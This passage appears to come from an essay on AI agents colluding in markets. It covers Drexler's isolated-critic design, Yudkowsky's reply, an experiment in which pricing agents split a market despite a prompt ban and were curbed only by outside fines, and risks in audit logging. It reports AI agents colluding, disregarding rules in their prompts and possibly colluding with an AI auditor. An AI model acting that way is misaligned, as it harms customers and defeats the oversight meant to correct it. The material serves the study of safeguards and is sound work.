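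*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* goes further and proposes making the conditions that disrupt collusion part of how people use AI. In Drexler's proposal, several AI systems suggest answers to a difficult question, others look for errors, and humans choose among the answers. The systems have different training, information and tasks, and can exchange only the messages their work requires.

In such a group, a single honest critic can expose a false answer, so collusion fails unless every critic joins in. Drexler would also use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems. In repeated-game terms, such a system has no record of who cheated and expects no later rounds in which to punish them. Each system would have little information about the others' circumstances, so it couldn't be sure they were able to collude. Drexler's practical reason for this design is that varied proposals and independent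 criticism produce better answers.

Yudkowsky replies that these protections weaken as systems become more capable, because systems that can predict one another well enough can collude without messages or memories. Limits on communication also depend on humans finding every route messages might take, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used one that OpenAI hadn't intended.

Drexler answered that dismissing such a promising approach would require something close to a theorem, not general claims about smart entities. While the systems can still be kept from cooperating, he would also use them to design and test defences against stronger ones. His plan therefore needs the protections to last only until the defences are ready.

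Drexler's design is more convincing for a group of advisers under one organisation's control than for rival systems in a market. That organisation can decide what its advisers remember and whom they can contact, but no one controls all the systems that competing companies use, and many customers want an assistant that remembers their earlier work. Regulators could require some of Drexler's conditions, such as independent critics for high-stakes decisions, but preventing rival systems from interacting repeatedly would be harder.

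### A rule in the prompt and a fine

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares rules with enforcement most directly. In its market, two agents could collude by each taking over one of two products. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score depended on how much more the agents specialised, and how much more concentrated each product's sales became, than in the competitive equilibrium.

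The experiment covered six combinations of models, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, the prompt also forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored the agents' output and could issue warnings, fine them or suspend them from the market. The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

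| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the average score in all six combinations. The ban in the prompt had little overall effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). So a company that tells its pricing agent not to collude shouldn't assume that the agent will obey.

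Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of enforcement with a simple condition. If p is the chance that collusion triggers a sanction and S is the cost of that sanction, colluding doesn't pay when

p × S ≥ the gain from colluding.

If a contract reviewer gains 600 dollars a month from collusion, the sanction would need to be at least 1,200 dollars to offset that gain if the authority catches the reviewer half the time, or 6,000 dollars if it catches the reviewer one month in ten.

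The threat of a fine alone didn't deter the agents. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It monitored the same kinds of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to score collusion, so the scores might miss other forms of collusion. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They also tested only two sellers, in a market where they could calculate the competitive outcome, which a real authority often can't do.

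Even for human cartels, fines don't fully follow this condition. A cartel that is harder to catch needs a larger fine to deter it. Connor and Miller (2018), in *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, found that US fines on members of international cartels rose strongly with the economic harm they caused, but didn't vary with the chance of detection and conviction in the way the theory predicts.

With AI systems, authorities must also decide whom to sanction. If a platform bans one model, its developer can release a slightly altered version under another name. A fine on the company is harder to avoid, because the company still has to pay it after changing the model. The fine also gives the company a reason to retrain the system or stop using it.

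An authority should also check that the systems are colluding before it punishes them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices sustained by threats need a different remedy from high prices set by agents that misunderstand their market. To tell the two apart, an investigator could cut one seller's price in a copy of the market and see whether the others retaliate. If they don't, giving the agents better information or introducing a competitor with better software may be enough to bring the price down.

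### Who should see the records?

Most of these tools depend on good records. Idowu and his co-authors recommend that platforms log agents' messages, actions and every change to their memory. Investigators could then replay a suspicious episode with the messages removed and see whether the agents still coordinate. But the same logs would also let rivals see each other's secret price cuts and confidential reports.

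The enforcement program in *Institutional AI* could have helped the agents collude, because both received a notice each round about each firm's standing with the program. In the experiment, the fines outweighed any help the notices gave. With weaker fines, if a notice showed that one firm was in good standing, its partner could infer that the firm had stopped colluding.

Publishing the records late only partly solves the problem. A system that learns in June about a discount given in January can still punish the rival that gave it, and regular reports can help even very fast rivals collude. It would be safer to give the full records only to an auditor and publish findings that don't identify individual deals or informers. Customers could still check the records of their own dealings.

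Random audits could keep some of the deterrent effect of public records without helping rivals monitor each other. The auditor might read the complete logs for one month in every ten, chosen without warning, and, for any collusion it found, demand a penalty large enough to make up for the months it didn't read. The systems would know they could be audited but would learn nothing about their rivals from the audits.

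This gives the auditor a lot of power, and outsiders would find its work hard to check. If it reads the logs with an AI tool that runs on the same model as a system under investigation, the tool could favour that system or even pass information to it. Idowu and his co-authors recommend separating the people who develop and run AI systems from those who audit them. The same separation could apply to the auditor's software, with a second auditor rechecking a sample of cases using another developer's tools.
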